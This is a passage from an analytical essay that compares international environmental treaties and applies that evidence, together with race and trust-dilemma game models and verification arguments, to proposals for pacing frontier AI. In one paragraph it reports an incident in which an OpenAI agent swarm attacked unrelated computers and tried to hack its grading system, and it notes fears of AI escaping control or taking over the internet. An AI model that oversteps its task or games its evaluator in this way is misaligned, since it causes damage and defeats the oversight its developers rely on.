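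The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods and mostly different countries. Murdoch and Sandler may be right that rich countries would have made much of their early cuts anyway, and Sunstein's figures for the United States support this. Swanson and Mason make a better case that the treaty mattered later, when its rules became stricter and covered developing countries. The rise in patents on CFC substitutes after 1987 suggests that the treaty also made the later cuts cheaper. The size of the treaty's effect remains uncertain, but it is unlikely to be zero.

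### CFC-11 returns

A large violation in the 2010s provides more evidence. Manufacturers had used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. After the 2010 deadline, emissions should have come only from old foam and declined gradually. In May 2018, scientists led by NOAA's Stephen Montzka reported that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or a quarter, since 2012. The increase almost certainly came from new production.

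In 2019, another team traced 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, where annual emissions were about 7,000 tons higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The team used measurements of polluted air reaching stations in South Korea and Japan, as its members explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The source of the rest was harder to find because most monitoring stations were far away. A later NOAA analysis of air samples from around the world traced most of the increase to three regions of Asia, according to Meteorological Technology International.

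The Protocol's scientific panel investigated the episode in Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*. The unexpected emissions totaled 120,000 to 440,000 tons between 2012 and 2019. Manufacturers may also have put 146,000 to 1.3 million tons into new foam, which will leak for decades.

Scientists took about six years to detect the violation, which governments' own reports had not revealed. They could detect it because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, so even distant stations could measure it. Stopping most of the violation took much less time. China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. The delay in detection was tolerable because the response window for CFCs is long.

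This gives the managerial school some support. The culprits seem to have been firms breaking Chinese law to save money, and publicity was enough to make the government act. The other parties never restricted trade with China, but they could have, and China exports a great deal, so the threat may still have mattered. The Environmental Investigation Agency, an environmental group that had investigated Chinese foam makers, warned that a crackdown would be only a temporary fix while demand for foam kept growing (EIA, 2021). It also noted that illegal trade had been a problem under the Protocol since the 1990s.

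The episode also supports Swanson and Mason's view that developing countries would not have given up CFCs simply because substitutes existed. More than twenty years after rich countries had switched to substitutes, some firms were still making and using CFC-11 illegally. Many more would probably have used it if it had been legal.

### Comparing many treaties

A study of one treaty can't show what makes treaties work in general, so two large projects had experts score many international regimes, meaning treaties and the rules and organizations that grow up around them. *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), by Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues, covered 14 regimes, two of them not environmental, and divided them into parts and periods to get 37 usable cases. The International Regimes Database covered 23 regimes, divided into 92 parts. For most parts, two experts gave scores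 independently, making 172 sets of scores in total.

*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared the two projects. Both found that regimes often make a difference, though they improve behavior more than they solve problems. The table shows how three conditions correlated with success. Each number is an average of correlations that control for one other condition at a time, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and −1 a perfect negative one.

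| Condition | Miles: better behavior | Miles: problem solved | Database: compliance | Database: problem reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem poorly understood | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Members' interests conflict | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Pushers have more power | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |

In both datasets, regimes did worse when the problem was poorly understood or the members' interests conflicted. Miles and colleagues found that having both was especially damaging. When a capable regime faced a well-understood problem without a serious conflict of interest, the odds of a major improvement in behavior were 19 to 1. When a weak regime faced a poorly understood problem with a serious conflict of interest, the odds were 1 to 8.

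The database gave little support to either side of the enforcement debate, since regimes that relied on enforcement and regimes that relied on management performed about equally. States also complied better with deeper and denser rules, whereas Downs and colleagues would expect deep rules without strong enforcement to tempt states to cheat. However, governments may adopt detailed rules mainly where they expect to keep them, so better compliance may not mean that the rules changed their behavior.

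The experts who scored the regimes had to judge how much improvement each regime had caused, so they had to imagine what would have happened without it. They also knew how each case had turned out, which may have influenced their view of who had been powerful or how hard the problem had been.

In a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a team led by Steven Hoffman and Mathieu Poirier combined existing statistical studies of treaties, as medical researchers combine drug trials. A search of 24,096 records found 224 studies, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

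In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. They found no significant effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Among these, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

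This suggests that Downs and colleagues were right, but the evidence is limited. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many treaties have enforcement mechanisms.

| Subject | Treaties studied | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the finding about enforcement rests on two environmental treaties, which may have succeeded for other reasons. Five environmental treaties are far too few to show that such treaties generally fail, and studies can fail to find a significant effect because they are too small or imprecise.

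Selection can distort these results in either direction. A government that signs an environmental treaty because it already plans to cut pollution makes the treaty look effective. A repressive government that signs a human rights treaty to improve its reputation makes the treaty look harmful, which may be why the team linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labor. They also found larger effects in studies that measured results from when a treaty was signed than in studies that measured them from when it entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations may change behavior. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change.

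### Separating the four explanations

There are too few treaties for researchers to make the ideal comparison, between treaties that differ in only one respect, such as whether a substitute existed. Even if each of the four explanations is reduced to one condition that is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and Miles and colleagues studied only 14 regimes. Dividing a regime into periods adds cases but little independent evidence, because the same states and industries appear in every period.

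The conditions also tend to occur together. In the ozone case, the United States expected large benefits at low cost, had the largest producer of CFCs, DuPont, threatened to restrict trade, and led the negotiations. Each of these made the others more likely. For example, DuPont's research reduced the expected cost. When causes nearly always appear together, a statistical model can't reliably estimate the separate effect of each.

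Studying more treaties would not remove selection bias, because conditions such as the cost of cuts also affect which treaties exist. Where cuts are very expensive, governments may never start negotiating, or may agree only on something vague. A study limited to signed treaties leaves out the cases where governments never negotiated and may record good compliance with the vague agreements, so it will underestimate how much cost matters.

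Even so, abatement cost has the best support of the four factors. It was much better than vulnerability at separating the countries that ratified the sulfur protocol from those that did not. It also fits the different American responses to Montreal and Kyoto and, if it includes the military value of what states give up, much of the record of arms control. Substitutes matter largely because they lower abatement cost. There is good evidence that trade restrictions strengthened the Montreal Protocol, but little evidence from other environmental treaties. The two datasets give contradictory evidence on power, even on whether it helps when the states pushing for a treaty are powerful.

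Low cost predicts whether states will agree to a treaty better than it predicts how much the treaty will achieve, because the cheapest cuts are the ones states are most likely to make without a treaty.

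## What limits on frontier AI would cost, who is vulnerable and who could lead

Abatement cost is the best-supported predictor of whether states accept a treaty, but nobody knows it precisely for frontier AI. Most current proposals call for pacing, which means slowing the growth of frontier AI capability so that safety work can catch up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes this from a pause, which would stop progress and might have to end in worse circumstances. He complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits it may not bring. Without an agreed definition, the cost of pacing is also hard to estimate.

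### What states would give up

A country that slows its AI development gives up some economic growth and waits longer for whatever AI can do for medicine and science. If it has leading AI companies, they lose sales. The country may also lose power to a rival that pulls ahead, because AI is useful for weapons, spying and cyberattacks.

Limits on frontier AI would affect much larger sums than limits on CFCs did. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, a leading American AI company, has been preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. This is a sales pitch and not a forecast, since such figures count everything that customers might spend, whoever the seller is. But even a ten-thousandth of that figure, $3 billion, is more than the value of a year's CFC production in the late 1980s, when the world made a little over a million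 metric tons a year, worth roughly $2 billion at the prices of the time. CFCs also brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, whereas Anthropic and its rival OpenAI sell almost nothing but AI.

Pacing would delay most of these gains, not cancel them. Suppose AI would eventually add $1 trillion a year to a country's income, and pacing delays this by one year. The country loses about $1 trillion once, then receives the same yearly gain it would have had without the delay. That loss is far more than the $21 billion the Montreal Protocol was expected to cost the United States, but far less than the cost of giving up AI.

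How much power a country loses by limiting AI depends on what its rivals do. If the United States slows down alone, it may lose its lead, but if China slows down by the same amount, the gap between them stays about the same. A state's abatement cost for AI is therefore high when it acts alone and may be moderate when its main rival acts too. For sulfur, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta could more or less assume that each state's abatement cost was fixed.

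### Shared dangers and rivalry

Vulnerability is even more complicated, because people worry about different dangers from AI. One danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who built them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written by the head of Anthropic, describes an incident in the summer of 2026 involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The swarm attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that was grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

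This is one executive's forecast, and it may be wrong. If it is right, the harm would spread beyond the country that built the agents. Computers in Shanghai would be about as exposed as computers in San Francisco. States therefore share this danger, much like that of ozone loss, and each benefits when any of them reduces it.

Each state faces a separate danger that a rival will use AI to dominate it. A large American lead would protect Americans from Chinese dominance but leave China more exposed to American dominance. An agreement can protect both countries only by stopping either from getting far ahead. A government that mainly fears a rival has a reason to develop AI faster, so this kind of vulnerability doesn't make it a pusher for limits.

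Misuse falls somewhere in between. Every government would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. But governments also want AI for their own military and intelligence work, and each would prefer to restrict only other governments' use. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

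### Who thinks the danger is serious

Governments will respond to the harm they perceive from AI, as they did with ozone depletion. Some of the strongest warnings in 2026 came from AI companies. At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favorably.

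Besides the OpenAI incident, Amodei's main reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He said this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

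He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

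Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in first place loses less than its competitors do from a rule that slows everyone, so its support for such a rule is weaker evidence of danger than support from a company that expected to lose its position.

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 percent of adults said this, while 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. The poll doesn't show how many people expect a catastrophe, since respondents may also dislike AI because it threatens jobs or uses a lot of electricity. It does suggest that limits might lose an American government fewer votes than their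 economic cost implies.

### Where governments stand

The typology of pushers, draggers, bystanders and intermediates classifies countries by how much limits would cost them and how vulnerable they are to the problem. Limits on frontier AI would cost the United States and China a lot, because they have the leading companies and compete with each other. Other countries would face lower costs. All of them are more vulnerable the more likely a catastrophe seems.

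| | Catastrophe seems remote | Catastrophe seems likely |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, China** | Draggers | Intermediates |
| **EU, Britain, states without frontier developers** | Bystanders | Pushers |

The American government has mostly spoken like a dragger. President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies,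 not to govern AI.

However, Bessent has named runaway AI and the use of AI as a weapon as the two risks that demand the leaders' attention, according to the Townhall opinion article *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. This is closer to an intermediate's view.

China's public position reveals less. China calls dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). This wording doesn't commit China to either advancing AI or slowing it. China's interests also differ from those of the United States. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would preserve China's disadvantage, while one that slowed the United States more would help China catch up. China could therefore be a dragger on one set of terms and a supporter on another without changing its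 view of the danger.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. These agreements do not limit how capable either country's models may become.

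The European Union and Britain have less revenue to lose. Google owns Britain's most important AI laboratory, DeepMind, and the EU's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, is well behind the leaders. Both acknowledged the dangers in 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and 28 countries and the EU declared that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. But neither the declaration nor the law limits how fast capabilities may grow, and on pacing both have so far acted more like bystanders than pushers. They also hope to build AI industries of their own, which a strict limit might prevent.

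Countries without frontier developers would mainly lose cheaper or better services. Many would suffer from a catastrophe they did nothing to cause, like the small island states in the climate talks. Some have more at stake, such as Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies use, and several Southeast Asian countries that earn money by hosting data centers. These countries matter to any agreement because a developer facing limits at home could rent computing power abroad.

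### How much depends on the probability of catastrophe

A simple example shows how a state's position changes with the risk it perceives. The numbers are illustrative, with one year's national income set at 100. A catastrophe would cost each state 500. If the United States and China slowed frontier AI development together, they would halve the probability of a catastrophe. The delay in growth would cost each of them 3, the EU and Britain 2, and other states 1. The agreement would also keep China permanently in second place, which would cost it another 5. If the United States slowed development alone, it would reduce the probability by only a tenth and lose its lead, at a total cost of 15.

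The table shows each state's net benefit, depending on the probability of catastrophe without pacing. The last column gives the probability at which the state would break even.

| | Cost | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, pacing alone | 15 | −14.75 | −14 | −10 | 30% |
| United States, joint pacing | 3 | −1.75 | 2 | 22 | 1.2% |
| China, joint pacing | 8 | −6.75 | −3 | 17 | 3.2% |
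| EU and Britain, joint pacing | 2 | −0.75 | 3 | 23 | 0.8% |
| Other states, joint pacing | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 24 | 0.4% |

At 10 percent, everyone gains from joint pacing, but the United States still loses by pacing alone. At 2 percent, everyone gains from joint pacing except China. The terms could instead let China draw level, but if the United States values its lead as much as China dislikes second place, it would then lose 3 and refuse. Only above 3.2 percent do both prefer the agreement to no agreement, whoever comes first. (Preferring an agreement to none doesn't mean a state will keep it.)

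The example leaves out that people who expect AI to become powerful soon tend to think both that it is more dangerous and that being first is more valuable, which makes agreement harder. Suppose the Chinese government reads a report and concludes that the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent rather than 2, but also that it would lose 30 rather than 5 by coming second. Its net benefit from joint pacing falls from −3 to −8. So a warning about AI can make a government less willing to slow down, unless the agreement also protects it from being dominated.

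It's also hard to infer a government's estimate of the danger from its behavior. Trump may resist guardrails because he thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely or because he values the American lead very highly, and his statement is consistent with both. The same circularity affected the studies of perceived harm from acid rain. Until governments publish estimates of the risk and of what restraint would cost, as the EPA did for CFCs, the typology can describe their positions on AI better than it can predict them.

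### Could the United States lead?

In 1987 the American government demanded deeper cuts in CFCs than DuPont wanted, but in September 2026 the AI companies were asking for more limits than the government wanted. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House later that month. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the government's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The United States may be able to lead an international effort to pace AI, but for now it is unwilling to, as Kindleberger argued it was in 1929.

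If the United States did want to lead, it could start by slowing AI development at home, as a benevolent hegemon would. The usual objection is that China, which is close behind, would take the lead. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy. These companies train their own models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, and may also steal American algorithms and models.

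This argument is strongest while China is still behind. Once its companies caught up, they would have less to copy and could advance through their own research. The time the United States could gain therefore depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which outsiders can't easily measure. In the example above, pacing alone cut the risk by a tenth at a cost of 15, and the break-even probability was 30 percent. If China slowed down as well, so that the risk fell by 30 percent, and the United States lost less of its lead, so that its cost was only 9, the break-even probability would fall to 6 percent.

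A hegemon that wanted to force other countries to accept limits on AI would do it by restricting their access to chips. Training and running frontier models takes enormous amounts of computing power, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best chips for this. The US government requires licenses to export the most advanced ones. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened these controls, closing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in data centers outside China.

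Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two American policies.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent computing power from US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
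| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By these estimates, American leverage is strong for the next year or two, but how long it lasts depends largely on Chinese chip production. The gap in capability is also smaller than the gap in computing power, since a country with fewer chips can use them more efficiently or copy results that took others many attempts.

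Other kinds of leadership require less power. In Young's terms, Amodei and the employees who signed the letter are trying to be intellectual leaders. Britain took an entrepreneurial role when it invited the United States and China to its 2023 summit. Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two countries use their dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Such efforts can prepare the terms of an agreement, as Tolba's did for ozone. But Tolba worked for a UN body that the United States supported, while the current US administration rejects global governance of AI.

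### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think American leverage could produce an agreement with China. They assume that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that binds both sides.

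The threat makes having no deal worse. At a 2 percent risk of catastrophe in the example above, joint pacing leaves China 3 worse off than no agreement, so it refuses. If refusing means losing access to foreign computing power, and this loss leaves China 4 worse off, it does better to agree. The United States can also make agreement more attractive by offering chips in return, which would reduce the 5 that China loses by coming second. The two methods work together, since the United States can offer to relax controls only if they are already in place, or at least believable.

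The premise is plausible, because arms control has often required equal limits. When the Townhall columnist mentioned to a counterpart in Beijing how long the Cold War superpowers had taken to start cooperating on nuclear weapons, the counterpart answered that things had turned out badly for the Soviets. One remark doesn't prove what the Chinese government thinks, but it suggests why an agreement that preserves an American lead might look like a trap to China.

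An objection associated with Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, is that tighter controls push China to make its own chips faster. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written after an earlier decision to sell China weaker chips, likewise found that the controls introduced in 2022 had "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. By Rhodium's more recent estimates, if strict controls made China's production grow quickly when it would otherwise have grown slowly, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the controls would have given only a temporary advantage.

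China seems willing to forgo some advanced foreign chips to become independent. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip it can buy with a license, but Bessent said it had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own. He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips, although he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, the threat will remain effective for some time.

China could also retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* says the country now depends less on the American market and has already withheld shipments of critical minerals and magnets, which many American industries need. If the dispute spread to trade as a whole, the cost would be much higher. McFaul (2026), a former American ambassador to Russia, warns in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales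 over a decade. As with the trade sanctions Barrett discusses, a threat becomes harder to believe as it becomes more expensive to carry out.

American policy has not been consistent enough to make the threat very convincing. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the Trump administration of selling access to American technology to the highest bidder, with no coherent strategy. The November rule went in the other direction, but Rhodium still expects a muddled policy between selling to China and cutting it off, because of fears of retaliation and shifting influence within the White House.

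Many supporters of pacing want to keep export controls whatever China does. Amodei proposes to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." As Rhodium describes the reasoning, the United States can slow down only if China does too, and controls can slow China without its consent. This policy is coherent but conflicts with Goldstein and Salib's. If the United States will restrict China's chips whether or not China agrees to pace, China gains nothing on chips by agreeing.

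## Could an agreement on frontier AI enforce itself?

A government may sign a pacing agreement because it prefers one to none, or because it would lose access to chips if it refused. It may still do better by secretly breaking the agreement than by keeping it, depending largely on how dangerous it thinks racing is.

### How beliefs about risk change the game

Suppose two equally matched states must each decide whether to hold back or race to build the most powerful AI. With illustrative numbers, parity is worth 50 to each state, winning the race 100, losing it 0, and a catastrophe −900, whichever state causes it. If both hold back, they stay at parity and run no risk of catastrophe. If only one races, it wins unless a catastrophe happens first. If both race, each has an even chance of winning unless a catastrophe happens first.

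If one state races alone and the risk of catastrophe is 3 percent, that state gets (0.97 × 100) − (0.03 × 900) = 70, and its rival gets −27. If both race and the risk is 4 percent, each gets (0.96 × 50) − (0.04 × 900) = 12. The table repeats the calculation for higher risks.

| | 3% alone, 4% together | 6% alone, 8% together | 15% alone, 20% together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
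| Only this state races | 70 | 40 | −50 |
| Only the rival races | −27 | −54 | −135 |
| Both race | 12 | −26 | −140 |

At 3 and 4 percent, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 12 instead of 50.

At 6 and 8 percent, if its rival holds back, a state gets 50 by holding back too and only 40 by racing. If its rival races, the state gets −26 by racing and −54 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. At 15 and 20 percent, a state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

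Only the risk differs between the columns. Racing alone stops being tempting once its risk passes 5 percent, but nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to tell 3 percent from 6. Governments therefore have to act on their beliefs, and two governments with the same evidence may disagree about which column applies. If A believes the middle column and B believes the left one, B will race, and A will race too if it knows what B believes. Even if both believe the middle column, each should hold back only if it is at least 74 percent sure that the other will.

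Monitoring can make restraint stable even at the lowest risks. If A discovers B's breakout early enough to race too, B's payoff is 12 instead of 70. Once the chance of such early discovery reaches about 35 percent, B does better by complying.

### The case that restraint is in each state's interest

The usual argument for racing to build superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if this is true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state in front. Its rivals would have reason to attack its data centers before it finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own country if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow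 the democracy it was supposed to defend.

They give each state a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. This is a trust dilemma like the middle column, but a much easier one, because a state should hold back if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. The threshold is 11 percent rather than 74 percent entirely because they think racing is much worse.

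They also describe a state that would race even though it takes the danger seriously. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs in two steps.

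| | Usual view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A mutual race could lead to loss of control, misuse or a preventive war, which lowers its payoff for everyone but doesn't change what a state should do. The payoff from racing alone may also be lower, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A small lead might not be decisive, and a rival that fell behind could copy or steal the leader's model or sabotage a data center.

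They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in the last column racing still never does worse than holding back. A state that races gets 3 or 1 and a state that holds back gets 3 or 0, so any doubt about whether the rival will hold back is enough to favor racing. Holding back is the better reply to a rival that also holds back only if cooperation is worth more than 3. They argue that cooperation brings additional benefits, but then their conclusion depends on how large those benefits are. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is. They add that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

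*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a catastrophe has to be before states stop racing toward superintelligence. Drawing on surveys of AI researchers, it assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose two states are equally matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By the paper's formulas, mutual restraint is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state holds back whatever the other does. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the winner's benefit, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

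A pause is harder to arrange when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 90 percent of the time when both states made the same choice, the state behind joins a pause only if a catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Below that level, the leader may hold back while the other state races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion." An agreement between the United States and China might therefore require China to take the danger more seriously than it would need to if the two were level.

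The model understates the disadvantage of holding back alone. A state that pauses still wins 18 percent of the time against an equal rival that races, so "pausing" in the model is closer to careful development than to stopping.

All three papers describe what governments should do if they hold certain beliefs, but governments may not hold them. Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on the risk they perceive, and argue that perceived risk is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. Much of this evidence concerns the views of researchers and the public, not those of governments. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and his administration has mostly talked about winning the AI race.

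### Racing and pacing over time

In these models each state chooses once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a steady rate, raising the threshold below which development is safe. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below this threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

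Suppose a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 12 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 4 percent, and that safety research can keep up with development at half speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 8 percent a year. If both develop at half speed, their profits grow by 4 percent and there is no risk of disaster. Racing together therefore adds 4 points of growth, which is worth having if the yearly risk of disaster is below 4 percent.

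A firm in the lead faces a different choice if its rival will race whatever happens. If it slows to half speed until the rival catches up, it loses 6 points of growth but avoids the danger for a while. Slowing is worthwhile if the risk is above 6 percent. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, these two figures divide the possible outcomes into three regions.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What is stable |
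|---|---|
| Below 4% | Racing only |
| 4% to 6% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 6% | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In general, the boundaries between the regions are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. The regions correspond to the three columns of the first table, although here the firms can respond to each other.

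Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research could keep up with development at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 3 percent, because firms would give up less growth by pacing. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader would give up so much by waiting for safety research to catch up that it races forever instead. Amodei argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, but this result suggests a limit on how long firms can safely put it off.

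Pacing is harder when firms can hide what they have built. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that breaks its word can race unnoticed during the lag and keep the lead it gains. In the lowest region, pacing is unstable however short the lag is. In the highest region, it can be stable however long the lag is, and in between it can be stable only if the lag is short enough.

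In the example, with profits discounted at 10 percent a year, pacing can continue with a lag of up to 11 years if the risk is 5 percent, but the lag must be less than two years if the risk is 4.2 percent. AI companies are growing much faster than the firms in this example. If every rate were ten times as high, the longest possible lags would be about 13 months and 2 months.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag. Their suggestion supports the one step Anthropic has committed to taking alone. But Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model that an AI system creates no danger until its release, which is doubtful when companies use unreleased systems for their own research.

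The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments would lose more than profits in a disaster, which should favor pacing. But a government may never reveal its military systems, so the lag could be much longer.

### A response window that shrinks

If a secret program is likely to go unnoticed for a while, each country needs to know how long it has to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how this response window changes during a pause.

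In the model, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their frontier AI but continue safety research. Copying the leader accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would therefore need 12 months, not six, to reach the level at which the leader had stopped.

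Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. It takes 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to respond.

Gan combines this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A successful breakout is worth 3.2, and a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. If monitoring exposes a breakout in time, the other country restarts its program and both get 1. Complying is the better choice if the chance of exposure is at least 32 percent, because at 32 percent the expected payoff from a breakout is 3.2 − (0.32 × 2.2), or about 2.5. A shorter window gives inspectors less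 time to find anything, so monitoring must be more intensive to keep the chance at 32 percent. A country will accept a monitoring burden of at most 1.5, the difference between the payoffs from complying and racing.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
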